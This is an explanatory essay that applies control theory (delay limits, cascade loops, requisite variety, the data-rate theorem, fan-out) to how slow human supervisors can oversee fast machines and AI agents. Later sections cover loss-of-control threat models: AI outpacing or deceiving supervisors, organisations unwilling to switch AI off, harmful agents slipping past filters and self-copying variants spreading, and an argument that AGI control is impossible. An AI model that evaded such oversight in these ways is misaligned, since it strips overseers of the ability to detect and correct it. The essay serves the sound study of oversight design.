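The reason is that the controller is always τ seconds behind. If it misjudges the state of the process, the consequences grow for at least that long before a correction based on a later reading can take effect. In the proof, the loop must cancel a motion that grows at the rate p to hold the process steady. Delay shrinks the signal of that motion by a factor of e^(pτ), so the rest of the loop must compensate by the same factor. It then follows from a theorem about complex functions that the loop must magnify a steady oscillation of some frequency by at least e^(pτ).

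Suppose a process doubles every 10 s and a supervisor's corrections take effect after 60 s. The process doubles six times during the delay, so an error grows by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. If the supervisor's instruments can be wrong by 1 unit, the process may swing by 64 units or more. Cutting the delay to 30 s would reduce the factor to 8, and cutting it to 10 s would reduce it to 2. Making the instruments twice as accurate would only halve the swing.

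The table applies the bound to two light sticks. It also gives the shortest stick that a person who responds to tilt and speed can balance, according to the formula.

| Delay | Shortest stick | Least magnification, 1 m stick | Least magnification, 0.5 m stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.29 m | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 s | 0.66 m | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 s | 1.84 m | 6.8 | 15 |

How much magnification a person can tolerate depends on how large the original errors are and how far the process can stray before it cannot be recovered. A person who makes small errors and has a wide margin may tolerate a factor of 5, but a factor of 64 would require readings far more accurate than the result has to be.

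Leong and Doyle also show that where a person looks affects how well they can balance a stick. The figures in the table assume a gaze fixed at least two thirds of the way up. If the person can see only a lower point, some hand movements and the stick's tilt cancel out at that point, so it hardly moves while the stick is falling. For a 1 m stick and a delay of 0.3 s, looking a third of the way up raises the least magnification from about 3 to about 18. Readers can try this with an extendable pointer while wearing a cap whose peak hides the pointer's top. A supervisor watching a badly chosen indicator has the same problem, and reacting somewhat faster would not make up for it.

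### Bode's integral and the X-29

A result by Hendrik Bode, an American pioneer of control theory, shows that a controller designer cannot avoid the worst magnification by suppressing errors of every kind at once. For each frequency of disturbance, from slow drifts to rapid shaking, engineers divide the error that remains with feedback by the error there would have been without it. The loop suppresses disturbances at frequencies where this ratio is below 1 and makes them worse where it is above 1.

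Bode's integral adds up the logarithms of these ratios over all frequencies. For a linear loop, the total is zero if the process and controller are stable without feedback and the loop's response falls off fast enough at high frequencies, as it does in most real equipment. A loop that halves the error over one band of frequencies must therefore double it over another band of equal width, or raise it by about 19% over a band four times as wide. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place makes it rise in another.

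When the system being controlled is unstable, the total is π times the sum of its growth rates, so the loop must magnify errors more than it suppresses them. In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers, Stein (1989) argued that the profession had given this result too little attention. He compared the logarithm of the error ratio to dirt that a designer can move around but not get rid of.

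Stein's main example was the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that flew from 1984 to 1992. At the critical design point, an uncorrected pitch error grew at a rate of 6 per second, doubling in less than 0.12 s. A pilot with a delay of 0.3 s would have magnified errors at least sixfold, so computers kept the aircraft steady. Even the computers could act only over a limited range of frequencies, and all the extra magnification had to fit within that range. In a simple estimate, Stein put the worst error ratio at about 1.7, compared with 1.1 from the same formula without the instability.

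The X-29 could not easily meet the usual military safety margins, and design teams blamed one another. A short calculation at the start would have shown that the aircraft itself was the cause. "Instead, we argued for years", Stein recalled, as quoted in Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*.

Jared Grauer, an engineer at NASA, later checked the estimate against detailed models of the X-29. At growth rates slightly above 5 per second, the models gave worst ratios of 2.0 and 2.7, where Stein's formula gives 1.6. The real aircraft was therefore harder to control than the formula suggested. Grauer concluded that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design.

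### What prediction can do

A person who knows how a stick falls can allow for their reaction delay by estimating where the stick is now from what they last saw and how they have moved their hand since. Kovács analyses a controller that does this continuously. If its model of the stick and of its own delay is perfect, the delay drops out of the equations and the controller can balance a stick of any length.

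A small error in the model brings the limit back. Suppose the controller overestimates its delay by 10% and must tolerate errors of 20% in the strength of its corrections. With a delay of 0.2 s, the shortest stick it can balance is 0.24 m, compared with 1.06 m for a controller that does not predict. With a delay of 0.25 s, the lengths are 0.38 m and 1.66 m. Prediction reduces the minimum length by more than three quarters, but both lengths still rise with the square of the delay. When Kovács considers errors in the estimated delay alone, a controller that predicts needs a longer stick than one that does not if its estimate is between 54% and 72% of the true delay, or more than 176% of it.

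The e^(pτ) bound also applies to controllers that predict. In theory, a perfect predictor with a 0.25 s delay could balance a 5 cm stick. But it would magnify measurement errors at least 70 times, and nobody's eyes and hands are accurate enough for that.

Researchers disagree about how much people predict when they balance. Kovács points out that somebody with a reaction delay of 0.2 s who balances a 50 cm stick without predicting could tolerate an error of only about 4%, which is less than the usual estimates of error in human vision. He takes this as a sign that skilled balancers predict. Nagy, Milton and Insperger (2023), in *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track*, compared controllers with and without prediction to recordings of 31 people, and delayed feedback without prediction matched their movements better. However, the participants used a 90 cm stick, which is long enough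 to balance without much prediction.

Experiments on standing show that people can adapt to delay. Models of standing balance put the longest tolerable delay at about 340 ms. *Learning to stand with unexpected sensorimotor delays* trained people on a robot that simulates standing, with a total delay of 500 to 560 ms. In a later study, *Learning to stand with sensorimotor delays generalizes across directions*, 24 people faced an added delay of 350 ms. Before training, they stayed within the robot's limits only about 63% of the time. They improved with training, and the skill carried over from one direction of sway to another. A limit derived from one model of how people correct their balance is therefore not a fixed limit on people. But these participants had time to practise with a delay that did not change, and a fall on the simulator did them no harm.

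### Processes that these limits do not cover

All of these results concern a person who has to keep an unstable process steady through repeated corrections. Stopping the process once can be much easier. In the earlier example, a deviation doubles every 10 s and the supervisor has a delay of 60 s. If the deviation begins at 1% of the size that does permanent harm, it takes 6.6 doublings, or 66 s, to reach that size, so an order to shut down takes effect 6 s before then. The same supervisor could not have steadied the process by proportional correction, which requires a delay of less than about 14 s.

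The margin depends on early detection. If nobody notices the deviation until it has reached 10% of the harmful size, only 33 s remain, and the order comes too late. The system must also have a safe state to stop in. A person can catch a falling stick and lay it on a table, but switching off an X-29's computers in flight would have left the pilot with an aircraft that nobody could hold steady.

The limits also do not apply to a process that is stable by itself, because its growth rate is zero or negative and errors do not grow if the supervisor does nothing. Delay can still cause trouble if the supervisor corrects too strongly, as people do when they keep turning a shower tap because the water has not yet warmed up. If a process stays wherever it is put and the supervisor has a delay of 60 s, correcting at a rate that would remove the deviation in less than about 38 s will produce growing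 swings. Gentler corrections work however long the delay, provided that disturbances are slow enough for those corrections to counteract. A fast automatic loop that steadies an unstable process can therefore leave a slow person with a manageable job, although the instability sets a minimum on the information that must flow through that loop.

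## How a slow supervisor can govern a fast machine

In 1960 Wiener wrote that people and machines work on such different time scales that they "do not gear together without serious difficulties", and he called this one of the chief causes of danger in using learning machines. But control engineers were already deliberately pairing fast loops with slow ones. In *Quantitative analysis of cascade control*, Franks and Worley (1956) used an analog computer to compare such pairs with single loops.

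### Why engineers make the outer loop slower

Cascade control puts one control loop inside another. The inner loop is fast and controls something close to the machinery, such as the flow of hot water through a valve. The outer loop is slower and controls what people care about, such as the temperature of a room. It acts only by changing the inner loop's set-point, and the inner loop moves the valve.

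This works because the inner loop has, in effect, already settled when the outer loop acts. Skogestad (2023) explains in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* how large the difference in speed must be. A simple loop's time constant is the time it takes to close 63% of the gap to a new set-point. The loop closes 86.5% of the gap in two time constants and 98.2% in four. If the outer loop is at least four times slower, the inner loop has almost finished each change before the next one arrives.

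The equation for the two loops together gives the same number. If the outer loop has time constant τ₁ and the inner loop τ₂, the solutions of

τ₁τ₂s² + τ₁s + 1 = 0

describe how the pair responds. The pair oscillates when these solutions are complex numbers, which happens when τ₁ is less than 4τ₂. With equal time constants, the outer quantity overshoots a new set-point by 16%. Real equipment has extra delays that make this worse, and Skogestad warns that loops start "fighting" at a ratio of about 3 or less. He recommends a ratio between 4 and 10, because wear or a change in the process can slow the inner loop and use up the margin.

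A pair of loops can even be unstable when each would work alone. Picallo, Bolognani and Dörfler (2021), in *Sensitivity-Conditioning*, give a small example:

x′ = x − 2y, εy′ = (x − y)/2.

Here x is a slow quantity that grows by itself, y is a fast one that follows x and pushes it back, and ε sets how slowly y follows. If y has already caught up with x, the first equation becomes x′ = −x and x decays toward zero. But y needs time to catch up, and the pair is stable only if ε is less than 1/2. The time constant of y is then less than 1, which is the time x would take to grow by a factor of 2.7 if left alone.

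Separating the speeds makes the whole system take longer to correct an error, because nobody can make the inner loop arbitrarily fast and the designer has to slow the outer one instead. Picallo and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need very different speeds. It sends the fast part a signal about how the slow part is changing, so that the fast part can adjust in advance. The outer loop can also sometimes be the faster one. *DC Microgrids with Nested Nonlinear Distributed Control* (2026) gives a stability proof for a power network whose slowest element is in the inner loop, though the proof still assumes that the speeds differ widely. A large difference in speed therefore makes many of these systems easy to analyse, although Wiener treated it as the source of the trouble.

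### A valve, a room and a person

Suppose a thermostat's valve loop settles in 1 second, and the room's temperature follows the set-point with a time constant of 10 minutes. Unlike the earlier thermostat, this one leaves no lasting error. A person checks the thermometer once an hour and adjusts the dial if necessary. The room responds hundreds of times more slowly than the valve, and six of the room's time constants pass between checks.

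If the valve controller measures the flow ten times a second, it makes 36,000 corrections between two visits, and the person doesn't need to know about any of them. If the water pressure fails for a second and the room loses 9 degrees' worth of heating, its temperature drops by less than 0.02 degrees before the flow recovers.

When the room is at 20 °C, the person turns the dial up to 22 °C. An hour later the room is within 0.01 degrees of 22 °C, so the thermometer shows the effect of the last adjustment fairly accurately. Adjusting the dial more often would give worse results. A person who came back every 2 minutes and turned the dial up by the difference between 22 °C and the room's temperature would have the dial at 25 °C after 6 minutes. The room would pass 22 °C and reach 23 °C after 14 minutes.

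People already hold this position in industry. Skogestad notes that decisions above the lowest layer of a plant's control system are often manual. The arrangement depends on three conditions:

1. The inner loop is stable at every set-point that the supervisor may choose.
2. The supervised quantity drifts more slowly than the supervisor responds.
3. Any harm shows up in that quantity.

#### An inner loop that is stable only at some set-points

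Suppose the valve loop has a delay of 0.1 s and corrects at a rate that would remove an error in 0.25 s. If the process stays where it is put, the loop can tolerate a delay of up to 0.39 s. But many valves respond unevenly. If the same small turn changes the flow four times as much near the closed position, the loop corrects four times as strongly there and can tolerate only 0.098 s, which is less than its actual delay. On a mild day, when the room needs little heat and the valve is nearly closed, the flow then starts to swing more than twice a second.

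The person at the dial can't damp those swings by hand. They can only choose a set-point at which the valve opens further, or switch the heating off. The thermostat's builder could have prevented the problem by testing the loop across its whole range, or by blocking the part where it fails.

#### A quantity that drifts too fast

Now suppose the valve sticks open and the room warms toward 40 °C. It passes 30 °C after about 7 minutes. If 30 °C ruins something in the room, an hourly visit will probably come too late, although hourly visits were frequent enough for choosing a set-point.

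In a heavy stone building with a time constant of 10 hours, the same fault would take about 7 hours to heat the room to 30 °C, giving the supervisor six or seven chances to notice it. The valve loop is equally fast in both buildings, but the supervisor succeeds only in the heavy one because the room there overheats more slowly.

Skogestad reports that when a process must never cross a limit, engineers usually move the job of enforcing it from the supervisory layer to the fast one. In the lighter building, a device could cut off the hot water at 28 °C. The person would still choose the temperature but would no longer have to catch the stuck valve.

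#### Harm that the thermometer doesn't show

A boiler can hold a room at exactly 20 °C while it leaks carbon monoxide. Both loops are stable, but the supervisor is watching the wrong quantity, so checking the thermometer more often would not help. Wiener's factory owner had the same problem as long as he watched production instead of unsold stock.

Choosing what to supervise is therefore part of the design. Skogestad gives the example of a marathon runner who wants to finish in the shortest possible time. A fixed speed is a poor set-point because the best speed is the highest the runner can sustain, and anything higher is unattainable. Heart rate may be a better choice.

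Wiener also described a person paired with a slower process. Science develops so slowly that 50 years are like a day in one person's life, and a scientist sees too little of that development to judge easily whether it serves human ends. The scientist has plenty of time to act but no measurement of the outcome.

### Fast loops that destabilise one another

Several inner loops can be unstable together even if each is stable by itself. Suppose that a heater takes 60 s to affect the thermometer and that its controller corrects at a rate that would remove an error in 50 s. With that delay, the temperature settles as long as the correction would take more than about 38 s, so this heater is stable. If a second, identical heater and controller are added to the same room, each responds to the whole error as if it were alone. Together they correct at a rate that would remove the error in 25 s, and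 the temperature swings more and more widely, a problem that testing either heater alone would not reveal.

*Five Rules*, a short guide to tuning controllers, recommends that coupled loops differ in speed by more than a factor of five, whether or not one sets the other's set-point. In this example, slowing the second controller to 250 s brings the combined figure to about 42 s, and the room settles again. Another remedy is to give each controller a quantity that it affects strongly and the others barely affect. If the process doesn't allow that, Skogestad suggests a single controller that accounts for all the interactions.

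These remedies work only if someone can see all the loops and has the authority to adjust them. Nobody can do this when rival firms run the controllers, as they did with the trading programs in the US stock market crash of May 2010.

### Supervisory control

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, made the study of people in the outer loop a separate field. Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* defines supervisory control as what people do to start, monitor and adjust processes that otherwise run automatically. In an article published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience.

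The machine's speed affects some of the six tasks more than others. Planning and programming can take as long as the supervisor likes, because the machine has not started. Learning mostly comes later. Monitoring, diagnosing and intervening, which correspond roughly to the stages of detecting, understanding and acting, must fit into the time available. A designer can therefore help a slow supervisor by moving work into the planning stage.

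A robot arm that T. L. Brooks programmed at MIT in the late 1970s shows how this works. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the arm on the nut and entered a short list of commands. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the arm met more than a set force, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go and turned it again. The operator didn't have to judge each turn, but could take over at any moment by pulling the control stick, or stop the arm with a button. When the operator took over, the stick and the arm were no longer in matching positions, so the system needed a separate step to deal with the mismatch.

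Supervisors can also have too little to do. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing number of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A person in such a job may respond more slowly than they would in a test.

#### Levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, introduced a ten-level scale for dividing a decision between a person and a computer. The table follows a later wording of the scale and adds a last column showing how much time each level gives the person.

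| Level | What the computer does | Time for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | No limit set by the computer |
| 2 to 4 | Lists the options, narrows them down or suggests one | No limit set by the computer |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No limit set by the computer |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes the action in time | The veto period |
| 7 to 9 | Acts, then informs the person always, on request, or only when its program calls for it | Whatever remains before the harm is permanent |
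| 10 | Decides and acts without involving the person | None is provided |

The later wording comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They also found a single scale too narrow, and they distinguish four kinds of work that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can have its own level. A medical monitor, for example, might collect and analyse readings by itself but leave every decision to a doctor. They add that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so a designer can't work out the person's remaining job by subtracting the machine's share.

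Some researchers on human-robot teams also object that supervisory control treats the handover of a task as complete, with the machine ideally finishing without anyone stepping in. They think people and machines often depend on each other throughout a task, so designers should plan for that cooperation instead of dividing the task between them.

Another weakness of the scale for a slow supervisor is that its levels don't specify how long anything takes. At level 6, the person may have ample time to veto an action if the veto period is 10 hours, but a period of half a second may be useless. The level also depends on which loop is being rated. The valve loop makes its 36,000 corrections an hour at level 10, while the person alone decides the temperature set-point, at level 1. A high level in an inner loop therefore doesn't mean that people have lost control of the result.

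### Accidents as failures of control

The same idea of layered loops underlies the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), a method for analysing accidents developed by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. STAMP treats safety as keeping a system within set limits, called safety constraints. A pilot keeps an aircraft within its limits, an airline supervises the pilot, and a regulator supervises the airline. Each layer sends instructions down and receives information from below. In STAMP, an accident can happen even when no part has broken, because a layer lacks the right information, misunderstands the layer below or acts too late.

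*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the model and its hazard analysis method, STPA, to systems that contain AI. Analysts use STPA to look for four kinds of unsafe action by a controller: failing to act when necessary, acting when unnecessary, acting at the wrong time, and continuing an action for the wrong length of time. Barrett and colleagues expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to overcome when people control AI, because people and AI may operate at such different speeds.

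In one scenario described by Barrett and colleagues, the AI acts much faster than the person supervising it. That person can't react to each event, so they have to predict what the system will do, and they may predict a complex system badly. Other scenarios unfold slowly. An organisation may come to depend on an AI system so heavily that nobody is willing to switch it off, or may relax its safety rules after a period without accidents that was only luck. Drawing on Leveson's work, Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and formal checks on changes, which would reveal that control is weakening before anything triggers an accident. People can do this even though they are slower than the system, as long as somebody keeps the audits and checks going.

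The study lists ways in which control could fail but doesn't estimate how likely they are. It examines only the simplest arrangement, in which a person directly controls a system that includes AI. Barrett and colleagues leave out automatic controllers between the person and the AI, higher layers of management and regulation, and interactions among AI agents. Their scenario about speed therefore involves a supervisor with no inner loop to help, and it doesn't show that a layered system would fail in the same way. They note that analysts have used STPA on organisations in which a chief executive directs thousands of people who together are far more capable than the executive, but they caution that AI may differ in speed and in how widely it can deceive.

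The framework was tried on one invented case, in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read chat messages and flag possible bomb threats. The agent reads far faster than any analyst, but its speed alone doesn't determine whether an analyst can correct its mistakes. If the agency acts on a flag only after an analyst has reviewed it, the analyst has time to read the conversation and catch a false alarm. If the agent misses a real threat, no flag appears, and an analyst has only until the bomber acts to find the mistake.

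## How much information and how many machines one person can handle

An analyst who reviews every flag before anyone acts on it has time to think if there are few flags. Even a slow machine can overwhelm its supervisor if it can go wrong in too many ways, and so can many machines that are each easy to supervise alone.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ross Ashby's principle of requisite variety describes one limit on how much a person can handle. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he used "variety" to mean the number of different states something can be in, and argued that a controller needs enough different responses to counter the disturbances it faces.

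Imagine a table with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response, and the resulting outcome in each cell. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a controller that gives the same response to two different disturbances gets two different outcomes. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of disturbance and 10 responses. However the controller matches them up, it must use at least one response for 100 or more disturbances, and by Ashby's assumption these lead to at least 100 different outcomes. In general,

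number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses.

To get the same outcome every time, this controller would need 1,000 responses.

Chin and colleagues count how much force a controller can apply, how often and how far away it can act, and whether its decisions ever use its full power as part of its variety, as well as its number of buttons. A crew that knows about only two of its ten switches effectively has only two switches.

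The law limits the number of different outcomes, but those outcomes may all be acceptable. If a room's owner is happy with any temperature from 19 °C to 21 °C, a controller can allow many different temperatures within that range and still do its job.

### Why one switch can be enough

Ashby's formula doesn't apply to a stop switch, because it assumes that the same response produces a different outcome for each fault. Cutting the power to a bench saw stops the blade whether the cause of the trouble was a loose guard, a jammed board or a slipping belt. If the formula did apply, a switch with two positions on a machine with 1,000 possible faults would leave at least 500 outcomes.

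The person at the switch also needs to know only that something is wrong, not which of the 1,000 faults has occurred. This may save most of the time they would have spent understanding the fault and deciding what to do.

A single stop button works only if the same safe state is acceptable for every fault. Suppose stopping is right for 990 of 1,000 faults, and each of the other ten needs its own response. The supervisor then needs at least 11 responses and must recognize those ten faults before pressing the button. The Ethiopian Airlines crew had a switch that stopped the automatic trim, but the stabilizer was already tilted nose-down, so stopping the trim was not enough.

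### One bit for every doubling

If a process has no safe state, somebody has to keep steering it, which takes a continuous supply of information. According to the data-rate theorem, a controller can hold an unstable process steady only if, for each deviation that grows independently, it receives at least one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, in the time that deviation takes to double. Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and separately Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, published general versions of the theorem in 2004.

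To see why, suppose the supervisor knows only that a deviation lies within a range 1 unit wide. One doubling time later, the range is 2 units wide. Pushing the process moves the range but doesn't narrow it. Learning which half contains the deviation brings the width back to 1. If such answers arrive more slowly than one per doubling time, the range keeps widening until the supervisor no longer knows which way to push or how hard.

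With several independent deviations, whose doubling times are T₁, T₂ and so on, the rates add up:

bits per second > 1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + …

The table applies this to some invented processes and to two from earlier sections.

| Process | Minimum rate |
|---|---|
| One deviation that doubles every 10 s | 0.1 bit/s |
| 100 such deviations | 10 bits/s |
| 10,000 such deviations | 1,000 bits/s |
| Pitch of the X-29 | 8.7 bits/s |
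| A 40 cm stick on a fingertip, free to fall in two directions | 17.5 bits/s |

These minimums assume that the controller knows exactly how the process behaves, receives every bit without error and makes the best possible use of it. Even then, a rate just above the minimum may let the deviation swing very widely, and reaction delay magnifies errors further. The theorem can show that a supervisor's task is impossible, but not that it is feasible.

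Deviations count separately only if they are independent. If a faulty update makes 10,000 copies of a program drift in the same way, and the same correction works on all of them, they count as one deviation. A process that is stable by itself needs no information to stay steady.

### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates how much information people can handle from the number of different actions a person could have chosen in a given time. It leaves out variation that doesn't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. An expert typist makes about 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit, so the rate is about 10 bits per second. Most people type more slowly. The 168,000 volunteers in one typing study averaged 51 words a minute (The New York Times, 2024), which is about 4 bits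 per second by the same arithmetic.

Fingers don't seem to limit how fast people process information. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder took 5.5 s to study a cube that could have been in any of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. The record for memorizing binary digits is 4.9 bits per second, and professional players of the video game StarCraft reach about 10. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people managed 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second with a computer mouse, but less than 0.5 with a brain-computer interface meant to do the same job.

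The figure of 10 bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister list some rates that are several times higher, including 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects.

Neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei of Case Western Reserve University told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that counting them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". The data-rate theorem supports this, since balancing a 40 cm stick on a fingertip takes at least 17.5 bits per second. But Sauerbrei accepted the low figure for conscious tasks. Another neuroscientist, Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, suggested in Scientific American that neural engineering may never get around the limit.

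Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, offers a way to reconcile the two views. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few choices a second about which face to turn. Practised movements, reflexes and the mechanics of the cube turn each choice into precise finger movements. The estimate of 10 bits per second doesn't count those finger movements. A pilot flying by hand can rely on similar practised movements and reflexes, but somebody reading unfamiliar alarms mostly can't. Jiang adds that the measurements all come from people using their bodies in the ordinary way, so they don't rule out faster planning inside the brain.

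These disputes make little difference for a supervisor of 10,000 independent deviations that each double every 10 s. The supervisor would need to process at least 1,000 bits per second, which is 100 times the usual estimate of what a person can handle and 20 times the highest rate in Zheng and Meister's list.

With 100 deviations, the minimum is exactly 10 bits per second, a rate a person might just manage, but the task is harder than that because people attend to demanding tasks one at a time. Scientific American quotes Meister calling the reason for this "a deep mystery". A supervisor who spends one second on each deviation returns to the first after 100 seconds, by which time it has doubled ten times and is about 1,000 times as large. To keep up, the supervisor would have to spend each second judging a correction to within about one part in a thousand, and could never take a break.

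### Fan-out

Researchers who study people working with robots measure a supervisor's capacity in time instead of bits. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University helped to develop a formula for fan-out, the number of machines that one person can run:

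fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

While one robot works unattended, a person can attend to others. To find how many robots one person can run, divide the time each robot works unattended by the time it then needs attention, and add 1 for the first robot. If each robot works for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one person can run 11. If each works for 30 seconds and then needs 15 seconds, one person can run only 3.

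The formula assumes that the robots need help one at a time. Suppose instead that both times in the first case vary randomly around the same averages, following the exponential distribution that engineers often use for breakdowns. By standard queueing equations, each of the 11 robots then waits more than 4 minutes on average for the person. The person is still idle about 16% of the time, because requests sometimes bunch together and sometimes stop. With waits this long, a supervisor who can keep 11 robots productive can't protect them from faults that do permanent harm within 3 minutes.

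In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) reported experiments that supported a version of the formula. They measured how many robots people could keep active and how long each robot stayed active, then used the formula to calculate the interaction time. Designers can use this method to compare control interfaces without having to time an operator's mental activity.

Later work found that the formula can overestimate how many machines one person can handle. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell added the time drones spend waiting while the operator deals with another drone, reorients themselves or fails to notice that a drone needs help. In a simulation, this reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even when highly automated drones needed the operator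 only for exceptions, the number was 36% lower than a model without waiting times predicted.

Software agents are much easier to multiply than drones. Suppose a company runs 30,000 AI agents at once. At 11 agents per person, it needs more than 2,700 supervisors on duty, and at 3 per person it needs 10,000. A single supervisor working around the clock and spending 2 minutes on each agent would take nearly 42 days to check them all, so each agent would have to work safely alone for about that long.

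Human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The article links this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. If review used to take a tenth of the total time, even instant code-writing could make the whole job at most ten times faster.

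This kind of bottleneck is safe as long as no code is used before it is reviewed. But it gives companies a reason to shorten or skip reviews, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether that is happening. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mostly from tests of what AI can do, may not show whether people's ability to oversee AI research is keeping pace with its automation. They propose measures to track both the automation and the oversight.

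### The argument that control is impossible

Some writers think that better staffing or better interfaces can't solve the problem. In his online essay *The Control Problem*, Remmelt Ellen (2023) argues that no method could keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe in the long run. He credits the reasoning to his mentor, Forrest Landry. Ellen uses AGI to mean machinery that learns and can maintain and replace its own parts without people. The controller in his argument is whatever safeguards people build into the machinery, rather than a human supervisor, so his conclusion would hold however fast those safeguards were.

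Ellen divides control into five repeated steps:

1. Detect what is happening through sensors.
2. Model the surroundings.
3. Simulate the effects of possible actions.
4. Compare those effects with what people need to be safe.
5. Correct them.

Every step misses some effects. For instance, sensors pick up only some of what the machinery does, and small disturbances can grow in ways that no simulation predicts. Ellen argues that the losses multiply from one step to the next. If each step handled 90% of the effects that reached it, all five together would handle only 59%. He believes the real share is tiny.

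Ellen then argues that some of the effects that escape control happen to help the machinery's parts last longer or get copied, and that evolution makes these effects more common over time. The parts also need conditions that would kill people. Making silicon chips, for example, requires temperatures above 1,400 °C. Ellen concludes that the machinery would gradually make the Earth uninhabitable for people, whatever its builders intended. He cites an estimate by Landry that this would take less than 500 years.

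Ellen says he left formal reasoning out of the essay to keep it short. A commenter called Mitchell replied that the argument shows, at best, that control is impractical, not that it is logically impossible. Mitchell argued that whether an intelligent system can manage its own side effects depends on the system and its world, and that one could easily describe simple worlds in which it could. Mitchell also suggested using many independent safeguards, so that control would be lost only if all of them failed at once. Ellen answered that this works for aircraft software because engineers know what they have to keep safe, but that machinery that keeps learning and rebuilding itself would outgrow its original safeguards. He added that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development.

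Another reader accepted that people would lose control but hoped to give the AI a goal that would still lead to a good outcome. Someone replying to a related essay, *Designing for Perpetual Control*, pointed out that humanity is also a system that keeps learning and has to control itself, so the same logic would seem to apply to humanity too.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on those who think people can control highly capable AI. He writes that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that such control is possible in principle. That is a good reason not to assume success, but it doesn't show that control is impossible. One of Ellen's readers also noted that the famous impossible problems Yampolskiy lists have solutions under looser requirements. For example, a database spread over several computers can't be both perfectly consistent and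 always available when the connections between them fail, but engineers build useful ones by giving up a little consistency or availability.

### How far requisite variety supports the argument

Control methods probably miss most of a system's effects, but some work anyway. A thermostat doesn't affect the draughts, dust or noise in a room, yet it keeps the temperature steady. Ellen himself writes that the question is whether more control is possible than necessary. Ashby's law can't settle this, because it doesn't specify which outcomes people need to avoid or how many of the uncontrolled effects lead to them. Ellen's case therefore rests on his claim about evolution, which he argues for only in outline.

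Ashby's law also applies to the whole controller, including any equipment that helps the person. Suppose a supervisor with 10 commands faces 1,000 kinds of fault, and each command starts a program with 100 responses. Together, the supervisor and the programs have 1,000 responses, enough by Ashby's count. Zheng and Meister recommend a similar division of labour for paralysed people, who could direct a robot with a few spoken words and leave the movements to it. In Chin and colleagues' terms, people can lose control at a lower level and still have it at a higher one. For example, a manager who can't follow any single agent may still be able to cancel the project.

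Summaries reduce the number of cases a person has to tell apart. A panel that sorts 1,000 faults into 10 alarms loses nothing important if all the faults behind each alarm need the same response. If one alarm covers both a harmless fault and one that calls for an immediate shutdown, the supervisor can't tell from the panel which response is right, however quickly they read it. The panel's designers therefore have to know in advance which faults need different responses.

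Filters can save even more work. Suppose that 300 of the company's 30,000 agents do something harmful each day, and that an automatic filter flags 95% of these and 1% of the harmless agents. Reviewers then receive 285 real alarms and 297 false ones. Checking them all at 2 minutes each takes about 19 hours, so three people can do work that would need more than 2,700 without the filter.

The filter misses 15 harmful agents a day, and no reviewer will see them. The company can probably tolerate this if each has made a mistake in a document that somebody will later correct, but if one has done something irreversible, hiring more reviewers would not have helped.

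Ellen also warns that a safeguard that removes every harmful variant it can detect leaves the undetectable ones to spread. If the agents all start each day from the same program, the filter will keep missing about 15 a day. If they copy and modify themselves, the variants it misses can multiply, and its record on the first day would be a poor guide to how well it will work a year later.

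## Why people who watch automation miss the moment to act

A machine that rarely fails leaves its supervisor with little to do between faults. The calculations so far assume the supervisor is paying attention and still knows how to do the job, but long periods of watching weaken attention and knowledge.

### The work that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem, written by a psychologist who studied factory control rooms and flight decks. It describes a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and tries to replace them. The designer automates every task he knows how to automate and leaves the rest to the operator. The remaining tasks may have little in common except that nobody could work out how to automate them.

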